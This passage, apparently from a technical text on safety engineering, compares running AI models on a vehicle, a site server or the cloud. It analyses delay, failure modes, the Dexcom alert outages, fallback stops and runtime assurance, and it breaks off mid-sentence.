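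### Robot models under delay

Jiang and colleagues calculated how quickly the same VLA model would respond on different hardware and networks. It would take 53 milliseconds on a Thor. On a data-centre processor, it would take 8 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7, 28 over 5G and 273 from a distant cloud over 4G. They conclude that a server is faster than on-board computing except over very poor networks. Their calculations assume near-perfect software and a fixed delay for each network. In their check, real software reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed, and the calculations leave out slow spells like those recorded on the San Francisco drive. All the calculated times are far below 1.4 seconds. For a slow vehicle, typical response time therefore hardly affects the choice of where to run the model, which depends instead on the slow spells and outages.

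Many VLA models handle delay by *action chunking*, in which one call produces a sequence of movements and the robot carries them out while it waits for the next. This keeps the robot moving smoothly, but it still acts on old information. In the calculations by Jiang and colleagues, overlapping computing with movement raises the rate over 4G and a distant cloud from about 4 answers a second to 50, yet each answer is still based on a picture 273 milliseconds old. Long chunks make this worse. A chunk of fifty movements at 20 a second lasts 2.5 seconds, and a site vehicle that finished it before taking another picture would cover 12.5 metres.

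Delayed camera images can make a robot fail its task. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* tested this in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, a model that outputs actions in chunks, succeeded in 93% to 99% of attempts with fresh images. With images up to 10 control steps old (half a second in this simulator), it succeeded in 4% to 26%. With images up to 40 steps old, it failed every time. The comparison is hard on OpenVLA-OFT because it wasn't trained for delay, but a designer who moves an ordinary model to the cloud also runs it under delay it wasn't trained for.

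The paper's design, CloudEdgeVLA, sends a summary of the task from a large cloud model to a small network on the robot, which combines the summary with a current picture. In training, the researchers paired old summaries with new pictures. The design still succeeded in 64% to 78% of attempts with delays of up to 40 steps. On a real arm with 1,000 milliseconds of added delay, it succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with a still object and 7 of 10 with a moving one, while a rival method built to handle delay succeeded in none. With only ten attempts, 8 successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 45% and 97%.

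### Split designs

CloudEdgeVLA splits the model between the cloud and the edge. The split point determines how much data must cross the link between them and what the robot can still do when that link is down.

Designers can split the model itself, running the part that understands the scene on a server and the part that generates movements on the robot. Jiang and colleagues found this unattractive for π0, because the robot has to download the server's intermediate results before it can move. The download alone takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G, while running the whole model on the robot takes only 53. The robot also can't do anything new when the intermediate results stop coming. CloudEdgeVLA avoids the wait by always using the latest summary it has, however old. But unless the designer adds an age limit, the robot will keep acting on a summary even when it is a minute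 old.

*VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work over time instead. A large remote model generates some of the movement sequences, and a tiny predictor on the robot generates the ones in between from the robot's own camera images, without intermediate results from the server. The predictor has about 7.4 million parameters and takes 21 milliseconds on a small Jetson board, compared with 289 milliseconds for the large model on a workstation processor. In two pick-and-place tasks with a real arm, the combined system made 70% to 72% fewer remote calls. With objects in new positions, it succeeded as often as the large model alone, in 22 of 25 attempts at one task and all 25 at the other.

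Faster reactions also raised success rates. In two simulated tasks with moving objects, the mixed system outperformed the large model alone by 11.0 and 15.5 percentage points. However, the large model still made the first choice in every attempt and further choices at regular intervals. The trials therefore show that the predictor can fill gaps of a known length, but not how long it could work if the link stayed down.

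The clearest way to divide a safety-critical system between on-board and remote computers is by function. The on-board part detects obstacles, brakes and holds the vehicle still, while the remote part plans routes or suggests detours. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of the field, proposes a similar division, in which a local or edge computer handles emergency stops and a robot can reject any cloud command that arrives too late or breaks its safety limits. The on-board part must therefore be able to check each command's age and stop the vehicle on its own.

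The remote part of the system must also handle lost connections. When a link drops, a planner in the cloud cannot confirm whether the vehicle carried out its last command, so it should request the vehicle's position before sending another. Chen and colleagues simplify this by using stateless services, where every request contains all the data the server needs, so a new server can take over at any moment. Some tasks don't fit this pattern easily. For example, a program that tracks people across images needs a record of where each person was, so the vehicle must send that record with each image.

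### How far to trust the cloud

Engineers disagree about whether a remote model should play any part in a safety function. Foster (2026) argues in *The Overlooked Industrial AI Race*, an opinion piece for automation engineers, that hard limits and safety interlocks should stay in conventional, certified controllers and that AI of any kind should only advise and supervise. An emergency stop then never depends on a third party's network, and engineers can trace why it did or didn't work. The delay and availability figures support this position for the site vehicles. The position is weaker on perception, however. A conventional controller can limit a vehicle's speed or stop it for anything solid in its path, but recognising that a worker is about to step into the road takes a trained model, and a small model may miss things that a large one would catch.

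Schafhalter and colleagues argued in 2023 that a car should run its own model on every picture, send some pictures to a larger model in the cloud as well, and use the cloud's answer if it arrives before a deadline. They tested this in a simulator with a car approaching a motorcycle stopped behind a traffic jam. At high speeds, such as 22 metres per second, quick access to the better cloud model was critical for avoiding a collision. When the cloud was slow to answer, a car that relied on it alone did worse than one that relied on its own computer, for instance at 18 metres per second with a response time of 3 seconds.

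Even in the case that favours the cloud, its advantage depends on the network. One detector took 408 milliseconds on the car's processor and 118 in the cloud. With the median round trip of 68 milliseconds, the cloud's answer came 222 milliseconds sooner, which was enough to prevent the collision. With a 90th-percentile round trip, it would have come 46 milliseconds later than the car's.

The *TURBO* study then tested the idea under realistic bandwidth. Sending everything to one larger cloud model improved accuracy by less than 2%, because the pictures took too long to arrive. Schafhalter and colleagues raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points in simulation by continually choosing which cameras to send, how strongly to compress them and which cloud model to use. They also tested the system for two hours in a three-camera car driven by a human. In a good five-minute stretch, 88% of requests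 came back in time and average accuracy rose by 4.1 points. When the connection was poor, the system kept using its local results. Bandwidth fell as low as 0.8 megabits per second, which the researchers attribute partly to their antenna.

They call the approach "strictly better" than using local models only. This is plausible for average accuracy but too strong as a claim about safety, because of how the 2023 design combines answers. If the car is still waiting for a cloud answer when the local one is ready, it holds the local one back until the deadline. For a site vehicle with a local answer ready after 150 milliseconds and a deadline of 500 milliseconds, the wait would add 1.75 metres to the stopping distance. The design also lets the cloud's answer replace the local one. A cloud model that is better on average can still miss a person whom the smaller local model has found, and the car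 would then discard the correct detection.

Both problems disappear if the vehicle brakes as soon as either model detects a person and neither model can cancel the other's stop. The cloud model can then make the vehicle more cautious but not less. However, false alarms become more frequent because a mistaken detection by either model stops the vehicle, and each stop may lead to a call to an operator.

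Under this rule the two positions differ little, but one disagreement remains. Since the larger model will sometimes be unavailable, the vehicle has to be safe enough with the small one. A designer can't excuse a weak on-board detector by pointing to a strong one in the cloud, unless the vehicle slows down whenever the strong one is unavailable. The cloud is much easier to justify when nothing urgent depends on the answer. A robot that stands still while it plans, for example, loses little if the answer is occasionally late. *FogROS2* (2022), an earlier version of the robot software that Chen and colleagues extended, cut the time to plan a grasp from 14 seconds to 1.2 by moving the calculation to the cloud.

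### The choice for the site vehicles

The designer puts a detector of D1's size and the automatic brake on board the transport vehicles. Confirming an obstacle takes three pictures, so the delay is about 0.4 seconds and the vehicle stops in 7 metres. A larger detector runs on the site server and can only add stops. The server also suggests detours for operators to approve. Route planning for the next day can run in the cloud if it needs no pictures.

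This depends on D1 finding people reliably enough within 12 metres, which only tests on the site can establish. If D1 does badly, for example with workers in protective suits, the designer could run the larger D4 on board and lower the speed limit from 5 to 4.5 metres per second. Three pictures would take 1.6 seconds, and the vehicle would stop in about 11.4 metres, just within the range of its sensors.

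## Finding how each combination can fail

The designer of the site vehicles has put a small detector on board, a larger one on the site server and route planning in the cloud. The designer must next find out how this arrangement could fail and whether another would fail less dangerously. To compare them, the designer draws up a failure table with a row for each placement and a column for each control state, and asks for every cell what can fail, who notices, how soon, and what still works.

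The table below gives one example failure per cell for three of the six control states. A working version would have several failures in each cell and a row for each split design.

| Placement | Driving alone | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device | The detector misses people in new protective suits. Nobody notices before a near miss. An operator can still stop the vehicle for slow hazards. | The operator's advice does not arrive. The vehicle detects this when its waiting time runs out. Its detector and brakes still work. | The picture freezes while commands still get through. The operator notices, perhaps after several seconds. Steering and brakes still work. |
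| Site server | Answers arrive two seconds late. The vehicle detects this only if it checks their age. The brakes still work. | The server suggests a detour along a closed road. The operator notices if the closure is visible on the screen. The vehicle still stops for obstacles. | An operator in another town loses the connection to the site. A timer on the vehicle detects this within half a second. The server and the controlled stop still work. |
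| Cloud | The supplier changes the model. Nobody notices until the vehicles behave differently. The link and the operators still work. | The login service rejects the vehicles while the model runs normally. The vehicles detect this at their next request. Operators still see the pictures if they use a separate login. | The link fails and cuts off both model and operator. A timer on the vehicle detects this within half a second. The controlled stop still works. |

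The controlled stop may not stop the vehicle when the picture freezes, because it applies the brakes only when commands stop arriving. An operator who hasn't noticed that the picture is frozen will keep sending commands, so the vehicle will keep moving beside the trench at 1 metre per second. The designer therefore also needs a check on the age of the pictures.

### Two methods for filling in the table

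In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part of a system can fail and traces the effect of each failure on the whole system. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts this approach to trained models by treating a model's weaknesses as its failure modes. If a detector is poor at recognising people in protective suits, the analyst looks for the cause, such as a lack of training pictures. The analyst then assesses how well measures taken before deployment remove the cause and how well measures in operation prevent harm from the remaining errors.

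In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst draws a control diagram showing who sends commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to give it, leave it out, give it too early or too late, or apply it for too long or too short a time. Adelard recommends such control models, along with models of the operators' tasks and the supply chain, because each can expose different problems.

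STPA can find accidents in which no part breaks at the critical moment. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes one at a mine in Western Australia. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and vehicles near two driverless haul trucks lost communication. The trucks were still connected, but they stopped because the system kept a protective zone around those vehicles. Staff believed that the trucks had also lost communication and could not restart, so they sent two workers to board them. Meanwhile, staff were deactivating the vehicles in the area. When they deactivated the last one, its zone disappeared, and the trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns and drove forward. One worker got into a cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

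An analyst using FMEA on the trailer might have recorded only that the trucks stop when it fails, which sounds safe. Using STPA, the analyst would ask when deactivating a vehicle is dangerous. One such case is when the vehicle's protective zone is holding back a truck that someone is about to board. The analyst would find this case only if the diagram included the ordinary vehicles as well as the trucks.

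The table should also cover what happens when a fault ends. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) describes an excavator operator who left his cab during a communications outage. The connection returned while he was walking back, and a driverless truck reversed into the excavator. He was not hurt.

### When nobody has defined failure

Both methods depend on the analyst being able to recognise a failure. This is often difficult for a trained model, because the training data take the place of a specification. Adelard points out that nobody can list all the ways the model might fail unless someone can state the right output for every input.

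Burton proposes specifying the safety requirement more precisely, even if the task as a whole remains vague. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" has to be expanded to define what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the system must detect one, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many errors in a row the system can tolerate.

The last item matters for the site vehicle, which brakes only after three successive detections. The on-board detector takes 136 milliseconds per picture, so it can process about ten pictures in the 1.4 seconds before the vehicle must brake. A usable requirement could be that the detector finds any person who is within 12 metres and at least half visible in three successive pictures among the first ten. A detector that kept finding a worker in two pictures and missing him in the third would detect him in seven of the ten pictures but never trigger the brake.

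Burton writes such a requirement as a contract. For every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

where A is what the designer assumes about the input, M(i) is the system's output and G is what that output must guarantee. Nobody can prove this for all inputs, so the designer estimates a failure rate from tests:

λ = (inputs that satisfy A but violate G) / (inputs that satisfy A)

The requirement counts as met if 1 − λ is above an agreed threshold. This estimate treats all test inputs as equally likely, but some are more likely than others in operation.

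Suppose the designer stages 9,000 encounters with workers in clear air, of which 9 fail, and 1,000 in steam, of which 50 fail. The measured failure rate is 59/10,000, or 0.59%. In winter, steam blows across the roads more often, and 40% of real encounters take place in it. The failure rate is then 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.06%, about three and a half times the measured rate. Engineers call this kind of change in the inputs "drift". It is hard to notice because the model has not changed and every part still works.

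### Silent faults on the device

Adelard uses the word *pathology* for unwanted AI behaviour and *symptom* for any observable sign of it. Some pathologies, such as a wrong but highly plausible answer, have no visible symptom. The confidence score that many models attach to their answers is of limited help. Adelard warns against treating it as a probability or using it in reliability calculations.

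Compressing a model can introduce faults that its overall accuracy does not reveal. Engineers often shrink a model to fit a vehicle's small computer, for instance by storing its weights with less precision, and then check that its accuracy has held up. But two models that are each right on 97% of the test pictures can still disagree on up to 6% of them, if their errors fall on different pictures. The compressed model might be better at recognising distant vehicles but worse at recognising crouching workers. The designer should therefore compare the original and compressed models picture by picture, and run the safety tests on the version that will go into the vehicle.

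Different versions of the software can also fail differently. Glucose monitors made by the US company Dexcom are an example, although the faults were in ordinary software, not a trained model. A sensor on the skin measures the wearer's glucose, and a phone app raises an alarm if the level is too high or too low. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2025), a notice from the US medical device regulator, some versions of the app did not give the expected "Sensor Failed" alert when the transmitter reported a hardware or firmware failure. The app stopped showing glucose values and returned to the screen for starting a sensor, so a wearer who wasn't looking could miss a dangerous change. There were 907,842 affected products in commerce, according to the notice. On 24 July 2025, Dexcom told users to update, but it did not plan to block the faulty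 versions until after 20 August, so for almost four weeks some users could have the fault while others did not.

A fault may also appear only under an unusual combination of settings. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dexcom G6 CGM App for iOS* (2020) concerns an earlier app whose low-glucose alarm did not alert users properly if they had turned on an alert schedule more than 30 days after installing the app. Testing a newly installed app would not have found the fault.

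Hardware faults can change a model's answers without stopping it. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that shrinking chip structures have raised the rate of physical faults, including errors in computation. If a weight is stored as an 8-bit integer, which has 256 possible values, flipping its lowest bit changes it by 1, while flipping its highest bit changes it by 128. Either way, the model may keep producing answers in the usual format. A checksum can detect a changed weight, but not a processor that miscalculates with correct weights. The vehicle can check for such miscalculations by running the model on a test picture with a known answer.

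Overheating delays the on-board detector's answers without making them wrong. If heat doubles the detector's time per picture to 272 milliseconds, three pictures take 0.8 seconds and the vehicle stops in 9.1 metres, within its 12-metre range of vision. At four times the normal time, it needs 13.2 metres. The longest time that still lets it stop within 12 metres is about 467 milliseconds per picture, or 3.4 times the normal figure. Nobody watching the vehicle on an empty road would see the delay, so the vehicle has to measure it.

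The designer also has to ask whether the large detector on the site server would catch what the small one misses. A hardware fault usually affects one vehicle, but a gap in the model's training affects all 40 because they run the same model. Adelard doubts that small variations in training make models reliably different, and sees incomplete requirements and incorrect training data as more significant shared causes of failure. If neither detector was trained on pictures of the new suits, both may miss the same worker.

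### Silent faults in the cloud

A late answer can look like a fresh one unless it includes the time of the measurement it is based on. *Design and formative usability evaluation of a prototype integrated digital health platform* describes a health-coaching app that receives Dexcom readings from the cloud about three hours late. The app displays the time of the latest reading, uses the data only to find patterns over several days, and leaves urgent alerts to Dexcom's own app. The site vehicles' age limit follows the same principle but has to be much shorter.

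An unannounced model change is harder to detect, because the answers still arrive on time and in the right format. Adelard notes that an AI component, like other software, gives the same output for the same input. The designer can therefore send the cloud model a fixed set of pictures every day and investigate any answer that changes. If an update alters the answers to 1% of pictures, a set of 100 randomly chosen pictures would miss the change 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a set of 500 would miss it less than 1% of the time. Some cloud models vary their answers slightly even without an update, so the designer first has to measure the normal variation.

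A service between the vehicle and the model may also fail while the model keeps working. Before a picture reaches the model, a login service has to accept the vehicle and a routing service has to find a server. If either fails, a supplier who monitors only the model would see a working model receiving fewer requests. The designer should therefore test the whole path from a vehicle on the site and list each service on it separately in the failure table.

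### The 2019 Dexcom alert outage

Dexcom's monitors also have a service, Follow, which sends a wearer's readings and alerts to the phones of parents or other carers. The readings pass through the company's cloud server, as Dexcom's *What do I do if I don't see my child's CGM values* explains. Forwarding them does not need AI, but warnings from a cloud model would have to travel the same way.

Follow stopped working for many users on the night of 29–30 November 2019. The monitor still worked for the wearer, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, but carers stopped receiving data and alerts.

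| Who | What they could see | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Wearer who was awake | Readings and alarms on their own device | Whether a carer was still receiving them |
| Child who was asleep | Nothing, unless the alarm woke them | Their own readings |
| Carer who was asleep | Nothing | The child's readings, or that alerts had stopped |
| Carer who opened the app | In some cases a blank screen or a "server error" message | The child's current readings |

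*Parents of Children With Diabetes Are Furious Following the Blackout* (Mukherjee, 2019) describes a parent who woke at 6 a.m. and realised that nobody had been watching over the child since 1 a.m. The app should have sent a "no data" notification but had not. If that notification depended on the overloaded servers, the same fault stopped both the alerts and the warning that they had stopped. *Dexcom took hours to alert diabetic patients their glucose monitors weren't working* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a 10-year-old whose glucose fell dangerously low while he slept. His mother found out only because his brother heard him moaning.

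Dexcom told Muoio, in *Weekend server overload brings down Dexcom's CGM alert feature*, that it learned of the problem early on Saturday morning. It posted one of its first public updates on Facebook at 8:03 a.m. Pacific time, after many carers had gone all night without alerts. The service was nearly normal by late Monday, but Dexcom did not fully resolve the problem until midweek. Mukherjee had found no reports of devastating health effects by that Monday.

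Dexcom said that an unexpected system issue created a large backlog that overloaded its servers. According to MedTech Dive, Dexcom's chief executive later told customers that the outage was partly due to features the company had not optimised for a new cloud provider. Dexcom had moved to that provider earlier in the year and said that no new update had triggered the outage. A change can therefore leave a weakness that has no effect for months.

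People disagreed about how much Dexcom owed the carers. Its user agreement told users to rely on the device itself if the online services failed. Weston Nordgren, a parent who also worked on a rival open-source system, told MedTech Dive that Follow was a "side dish" that many families had come to treat as the main course. That fairly describes the agreement, but its fallback requires somebody to hear the alarm and respond. A sleeping small child may do neither, so the carer is the fallback. To show this, a failure table would have had to be based on how families used the system rather than on the agreement.

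Dexcom has since set up a public status page. According to Dexcom's *My system seems to be experiencing an outage. What do I do?*, the company updates it every two hours during a known interruption. These updates help carers who are awake and suspect a problem. On 9 March 2026, some Follow users may again have missed notifications, this time for 71 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Dexcom Outage History*.

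The operators at the chemical site face the same ambiguity as the parents. A vehicle that sends no request for help may be driving normally, or it may be unable to send one. The operators cannot tell which is true unless each vehicle also reports regularly that it is working.

### A local model without its supervision

A model can run on the vehicle while some of what governs it runs elsewhere. NSPE's *The Engineer’s Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an opinion article by the engineer Steve Yates, compares such systems with the conventional controllers in a chemical plant, which store their own safety rules and apply them without a network. In many newer systems, Yates argues, the AI makes decisions locally while a cloud service enforces the rules, records the decisions and distributes new versions of the model. When the link fails, the AI keeps acting without that supervision.

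Suppose a site vehicle gets its list of closed roads from the cloud and loses the connection at 10:00. At 10:05 a gas leak closes the north road. The vehicle's camera, detector and brakes work, so its self-tests find no fault. It still has the 10:00 list, so it drives towards the leak. Control room staff can see that the vehicle is offline but not where it is going. If the vehicle can store only a few minutes of records, investigators may be unable to reconstruct its decisions. If the supplier withdraws a faulty model while the vehicle is offline, the vehicle keeps using it.

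Yates's evidence that losing the cloud connection is dangerous is mostly indirect. He cites a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, but concedes that the car was connected at the time. He also lists network outages, but concedes that they were not AI incidents. The outages show that connections fail, but not how often a disconnected AI then causes harm. The argument about the design is still sound, because a rule that exists only in the cloud cannot restrain a vehicle that has lost its connection.

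His remedy is to enforce the rules and keep the records on the machine, then reconcile them when the link returns. This would keep the site's speed limits in force during an outage, but the vehicle would not receive news of a road that closed after the link failed. The failure table therefore needs an entry for out-of-date rules as well as missing ones, with the longest time each rule stays valid, which might be months for a speed limit but only a minute for a list of closed roads.

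### Calculating the effect of a shared link

Suppose now that the site vehicles' model runs in the cloud and the operators work in another town. Suppose also, as before, that the link is available 99.5% of the time and the cloud service 99.9%. The model is unreachable whenever either is down, about 0.6% of the time. The operators are unreachable 0.5% of the time, if someone is always at the desk.

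The model and the operators use the same link, so every link failure removes both. Both are therefore lost for 0.5% of the year's 8,760 hours, or 43.8 hours. A designer who treated the two losses as independent would multiply their probabilities and get 0.005995 × 0.005 = 0.00003 of a year, or about 16 minutes, which underestimates the time by a factor of 167.

| Design | Time per year without both AI and operator |
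|---|---|
| Cloud model and operators on one link, wrongly treated as independent | 16 minutes |
| Cloud model and operators on one link | 43.8 hours |
| Cloud model and operators on separate links, with a tenth of each link's downtime in common | 4.6 hours |
| On-board model, operators on the link | 32 seconds per vehicle |

A second link helps less if it shares parts with the first. If a tenth of each link's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as the failure of a common mast or power supply, that cause alone takes both links down for 4.4 hours a year. Such causes are easy to overlook. Yates describes a 2024 outage in which one misconfigured piece of network equipment disrupted 125 million devices in the United States for 12 hours and took the emergency services' own network offline for more than two hours.

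The problem may not show up as a breach of contract either. Yates notes that many availability guarantees exclude outages shorter than 60 seconds, so they would not cover frequent 2-second dropouts, which are dangerous for the site vehicles.

The on-board figure comes from the earlier assumption that a vehicle's computer is out of service 0.02% of the time. Multiplying this by the link's 0.5% gives one millionth, or 32 seconds a year. The multiplication is valid only if the computer and the link fail independently, but the computer and the vehicle's radio probably draw power from the same battery. If the battery fails, the vehicle loses both, so the designer has to check that the brakes engage when power is lost.

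## Deciding what the system does when the link or the model is lost

A fallback can use only what still works after a failure, which the failure table lists for each case. The designer therefore needs a fallback for losing the link, one for losing the model, and one for losing both. Most machines rely on one or more of the six fallbacks in the table below.

| Fallback | What must still work on the machine | When it becomes dangerous |
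|---|---|---|
| Stop hard | Brakes and a timer that detects the loss | Somebody is following closely |
| Slow down gently | Brakes, and steering that keeps to the lane | Something is in the way |
| Hold the last command | Motors and steering | After about a second |
| Continue on a simpler local controller | Sensors, a computer, steering and brakes | The controller was not built for these conditions |
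| Return or land | Navigation, flight control and enough battery | Wind or distance uses up the battery |
| Hand over to a person on site | Brakes that hold, and controls on the machine itself | The person is far away |

Holding the last command needs very little equipment, but it works only briefly because nobody is steering. On a bend of radius R, a vehicle that continues straight for d metres is about d²/2R metres off its path. Suppose the link fails as a remotely driven site vehicle enters a bend with a 50-metre radius at 5 metres per second. With the half-second timer, it needs 7.5 metres to stop and stops 0.6 metres off its path. If it braked half as hard, it would travel 12.5 metres and stop 1.6 metres off, which is enough to leave a narrow road. A short hold is still useful because it keeps the vehicle from braking at every brief dropout.

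### When a hard stop causes a collision

Many designs for remotely driven cars brake to a standstill as soon as the connection fails. Brettin, Braun and colleagues simulated what happens to the driver behind in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025). They used drone recordings of traffic on a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit and selected every frame in which a car or van was clearly following another vehicle, which gave about 186,000 starting scenes. In each one, the vehicle in front loses its connection and brakes at once, and the driver behind reacts after a fixed delay.

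They modelled that driver in two ways. In the sudden braking model, the driver brakes at a constant 3.41 metres per second squared after the reaction time. Traffic researchers use the second, the intelligent driver model, to simulate how cars follow one another. Its driver aims for a gap of 2 metres plus 1.6 seconds of travel, about 24 metres at 50 km/h, and brakes harder the further the real gap falls short. The table shows the share of start scenes that ended in a collision when the front vehicle braked at 3.41 metres per second squared (hard) and at half that (gentle).

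| Reaction time | Hard stop, sudden braking model | Hard stop, intelligent driver model | Gentle stop, sudden braking model | Gentle stop, intelligent driver model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8.1% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 s | 27.4% | 46.7% | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 2.0 s | 49.0% | 73.1% | 19.1% | 35.0% |
| 2.5 s | 65.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 82.6% |

Simple mechanics explains much of the pattern. If both vehicles travel at speed v and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap of at least v·τ, where τ is the driver's reaction time. At 50 km/h and 2 seconds, that is 28 metres, however good the brakes are. This fits another of the study's results, that the collision rate was still 10.25% when both vehicles braked at 6.5 metres per second squared and the driver reacted after 1 second. If the front vehicle brakes only half as hard as the one behind, the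 necessary gap falls to aτ²/2, where a is the rear vehicle's deceleration, provided the front vehicle is still moving when their speeds match. At 50 km/h and 2 seconds, that is only 7 metres.

The highest rates, in the bottom row, do not describe a typical driver. American road designers allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice a hazard and react, a figure meant to cover slow drivers too. The sudden braking results are easier to interpret than those from the intelligent driver model, because they don't depend on that model's formula. The printed formula has a distance where the original model has the closing speed between the vehicles. This is probably a notation error, since the units don't work with a distance there.

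Brettin and colleagues stress that the simulation shows such collisions are plausible, not how often they would happen on real roads. They did not model how often a remotely driven car has another vehicle close behind it or how often its link fails. They also counted consecutive frames of the same two vehicles as separate scenes, and the 63 scenes that ended in a collision even with no reaction delay all came from one pair. Automatic emergency braking in the car behind could soften or prevent many of the crashes, but they left it out of the simulation because they could not tell how many drivers have it and keep it switched on.

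These limits don't make the hazard negligible. A driver can often see a reason the car ahead might brake, such as a red light or a child near the road, but can't see that the car has lost its connection. Brettin and colleagues apply ISO 21448, a standard for dangerous vehicle behaviour that can occur without any broken part, and conclude that a designer can't rate these crashes as harmless or generally controllable, and that these crashes would add to those that already happen. The harm could be much worse if the vehicle behind is a lorry. Even if the remotely driven car is empty, the impact could hurt the lorry driver or push the car into pedestrians.

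The recordings suggest that many drivers don't leave enough room for a sudden stop, even though they are supposed to, so a designer has to plan for drivers who follow too closely.

A vehicle that stops without a collision can still put people in danger. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In Austin, Texas, a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers steered it out of the way. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the travel lanes of a neighbourhood with narrow streets. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several vehicles pulled over but still partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The collection doesn't count the stops that went well, so it can't show how often stopping fails, but it does show that designers have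 to choose where vehicles stop as well as how hard they brake.

The site vehicles face the same trade-off at lower speed. If a contractor's van follows one at 5 metres per second and its driver takes 2 seconds to react, the van needs a gap of 10 metres when the vehicle brakes fully, at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the vehicle brakes half as hard, 5 metres is enough. But after the link is lost, the gentler stop takes 12.5 metres, including the half-second wait, and the sensors reach only 12 metres. The vehicle can therefore brake gently only if something on board can still detect an obstacle and switch to full braking.

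### Keeping a corridor free

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich proposed a different approach, the *free corridor*. The operator's screen shows the path the vehicle would follow if it lost the connection now, and the operator drives so that this path stays clear. After a disconnection, the vehicle steers along the path and brakes to a stop inside it. It needs a stored path, working brakes and enough steering control to follow it, but it doesn't have to interpret its surroundings.

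The corridor has to be as long as the distance the vehicle covers before it stops. For the site vehicle, that is the same 7.5 metres at full speed, and 0.7 metres beside the trench. The picture on the operator's screen is also slightly delayed. If it arrives 0.3 seconds late at full speed, the vehicle is already 1.5 metres ahead of where the operator sees it.

Brettin and colleagues point out that no corridor length is ideal. An operator may be unable to keep a long corridor clear on a winding road or between parked cars, or may have to drive annoyingly slowly. A short corridor forces the vehicle to brake almost as hard as it can, which again risks a crash from behind. The corridor also doesn't account for people who walk into it after the link fails, especially if they were hidden from the camera. Human drivers also struggle with hidden pedestrians, but they can brake harder when one appears.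 A vehicle with a working obstacle detector can do the same, so the corridor works better alongside a detector than in place of one.

### Driving remotely only where the vehicle can stop by itself

Brettin and colleagues (2026) restrict where a remote operator may drive instead of looking for a stop that works everywhere. Their teleoperation ODD covers only conditions in which the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the operator or the connection. The rule applies to both remote driving and remote assistance.

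Their roadworks example shows how the rule changes a trip. As the car approaches, its automation detects the edge of its own ODD while it can still stop safely by itself. The operator may take over and drive in only if an onboard system can bring the car to an acceptable stop among the cones and workers. If the connection fails halfway through, that system stops the car. Without such a system, the car must stop before the roadworks and wait for somebody to come, even if the connection is excellent and the operator could easily drive through.

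The car's normal automation can't serve as the backup because the roadworks are outside its ODD, which is largely why the car needs an operator there. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose a separate system that only has to reach a minimal risk condition. ISO 23793-1, a standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, instead treats the manoeuvre as a function of the driving automation. A clear advantage of a separate system is that it may still be able to stop the car when a fault disables the driving model.

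A disconnection leaves the vehicle without a driver, and existing driver assistance can't take over. Brettin and colleagues explain in their 2025 study that automatic emergency braking only reduces the harm in an imminent crash, and that lane keeping and adaptive cruise control need a driver to supervise them.

The rule makes the safety argument easier. The vehicle's maker has to demonstrate the reliability of onboard equipment instead of a network it doesn't control, and if the connection is lost, the trip is delayed but the vehicle can still stop safely.

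The drawback is that remote driving can no longer rescue a vehicle everywhere. Companies often present remote operators as the answer to any situation the automation can't handle, but the automation often fails in places where stopping is also difficult. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a car whose automation can handle a motorway in sunshine and whose stopping system can also cope with rain. An operator may drive the car in rain but not in snow, so the authorities might permit the service only in summer. They also concede that the stopping system is in effect Level 4 automation, which drives under defined conditions without a human backup. Developers often turn to remote operators because such automation is hard to build. A stopping system needs to do much less than a system that completes whole trips, but it still has to work in places where stopping is difficult.

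Brettin and colleagues leave open whether operators may break the rule when staying put would be worse, for instance if a passenger is in danger or a vehicle could rescue people from a flood. A site manager might face this choice during a chemical leak, and should decide in advance who may authorise breaking the rule.

Brettin and colleagues also say that a stop counts as a minimal risk *manoeuvre* only if the vehicle analyses its surroundings. The site's controlled stop doesn't meet this standard, because the controller beside the trench detects only missing commands. The designer accounted for the surroundings beforehand by limiting the speed and admitting one vehicle at a time. This is reasonable on a private road where staff can enforce both restrictions, but it would be hard to justify on a public road, because nobody can keep other drivers from following too closely.

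### Switching to a simpler controller

Losing a model doesn't always mean that its answers stop. A model may keep running while its output becomes dangerous, and then a timer won't detect anything. Engineers deal with this through *runtime assurance*, and one well-known form of it is the Simplex architecture. It lets a system use a controller that nobody can fully verify, as long as simpler parts can take over in time. It works in four steps:

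1. The complex controller, such as a trained model, proposes a command.
2. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe if the machine carried out that command until the next check.
3. A switching rule passes the command on if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, or if no fresh command has arrived, it gives control to the simple controller.
4. The simple controller carries out a limited action that engineers can verify, such as braking. Control returns to the complex controller only under stricter conditions than those for leaving it.

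The check has to look ahead, because switching after the machine has become unsafe is too late. Suppose the designer adds a laser scanner to each site vehicle that measures the distance D to the nearest solid object ahead. The monitor lets the AI continue only if

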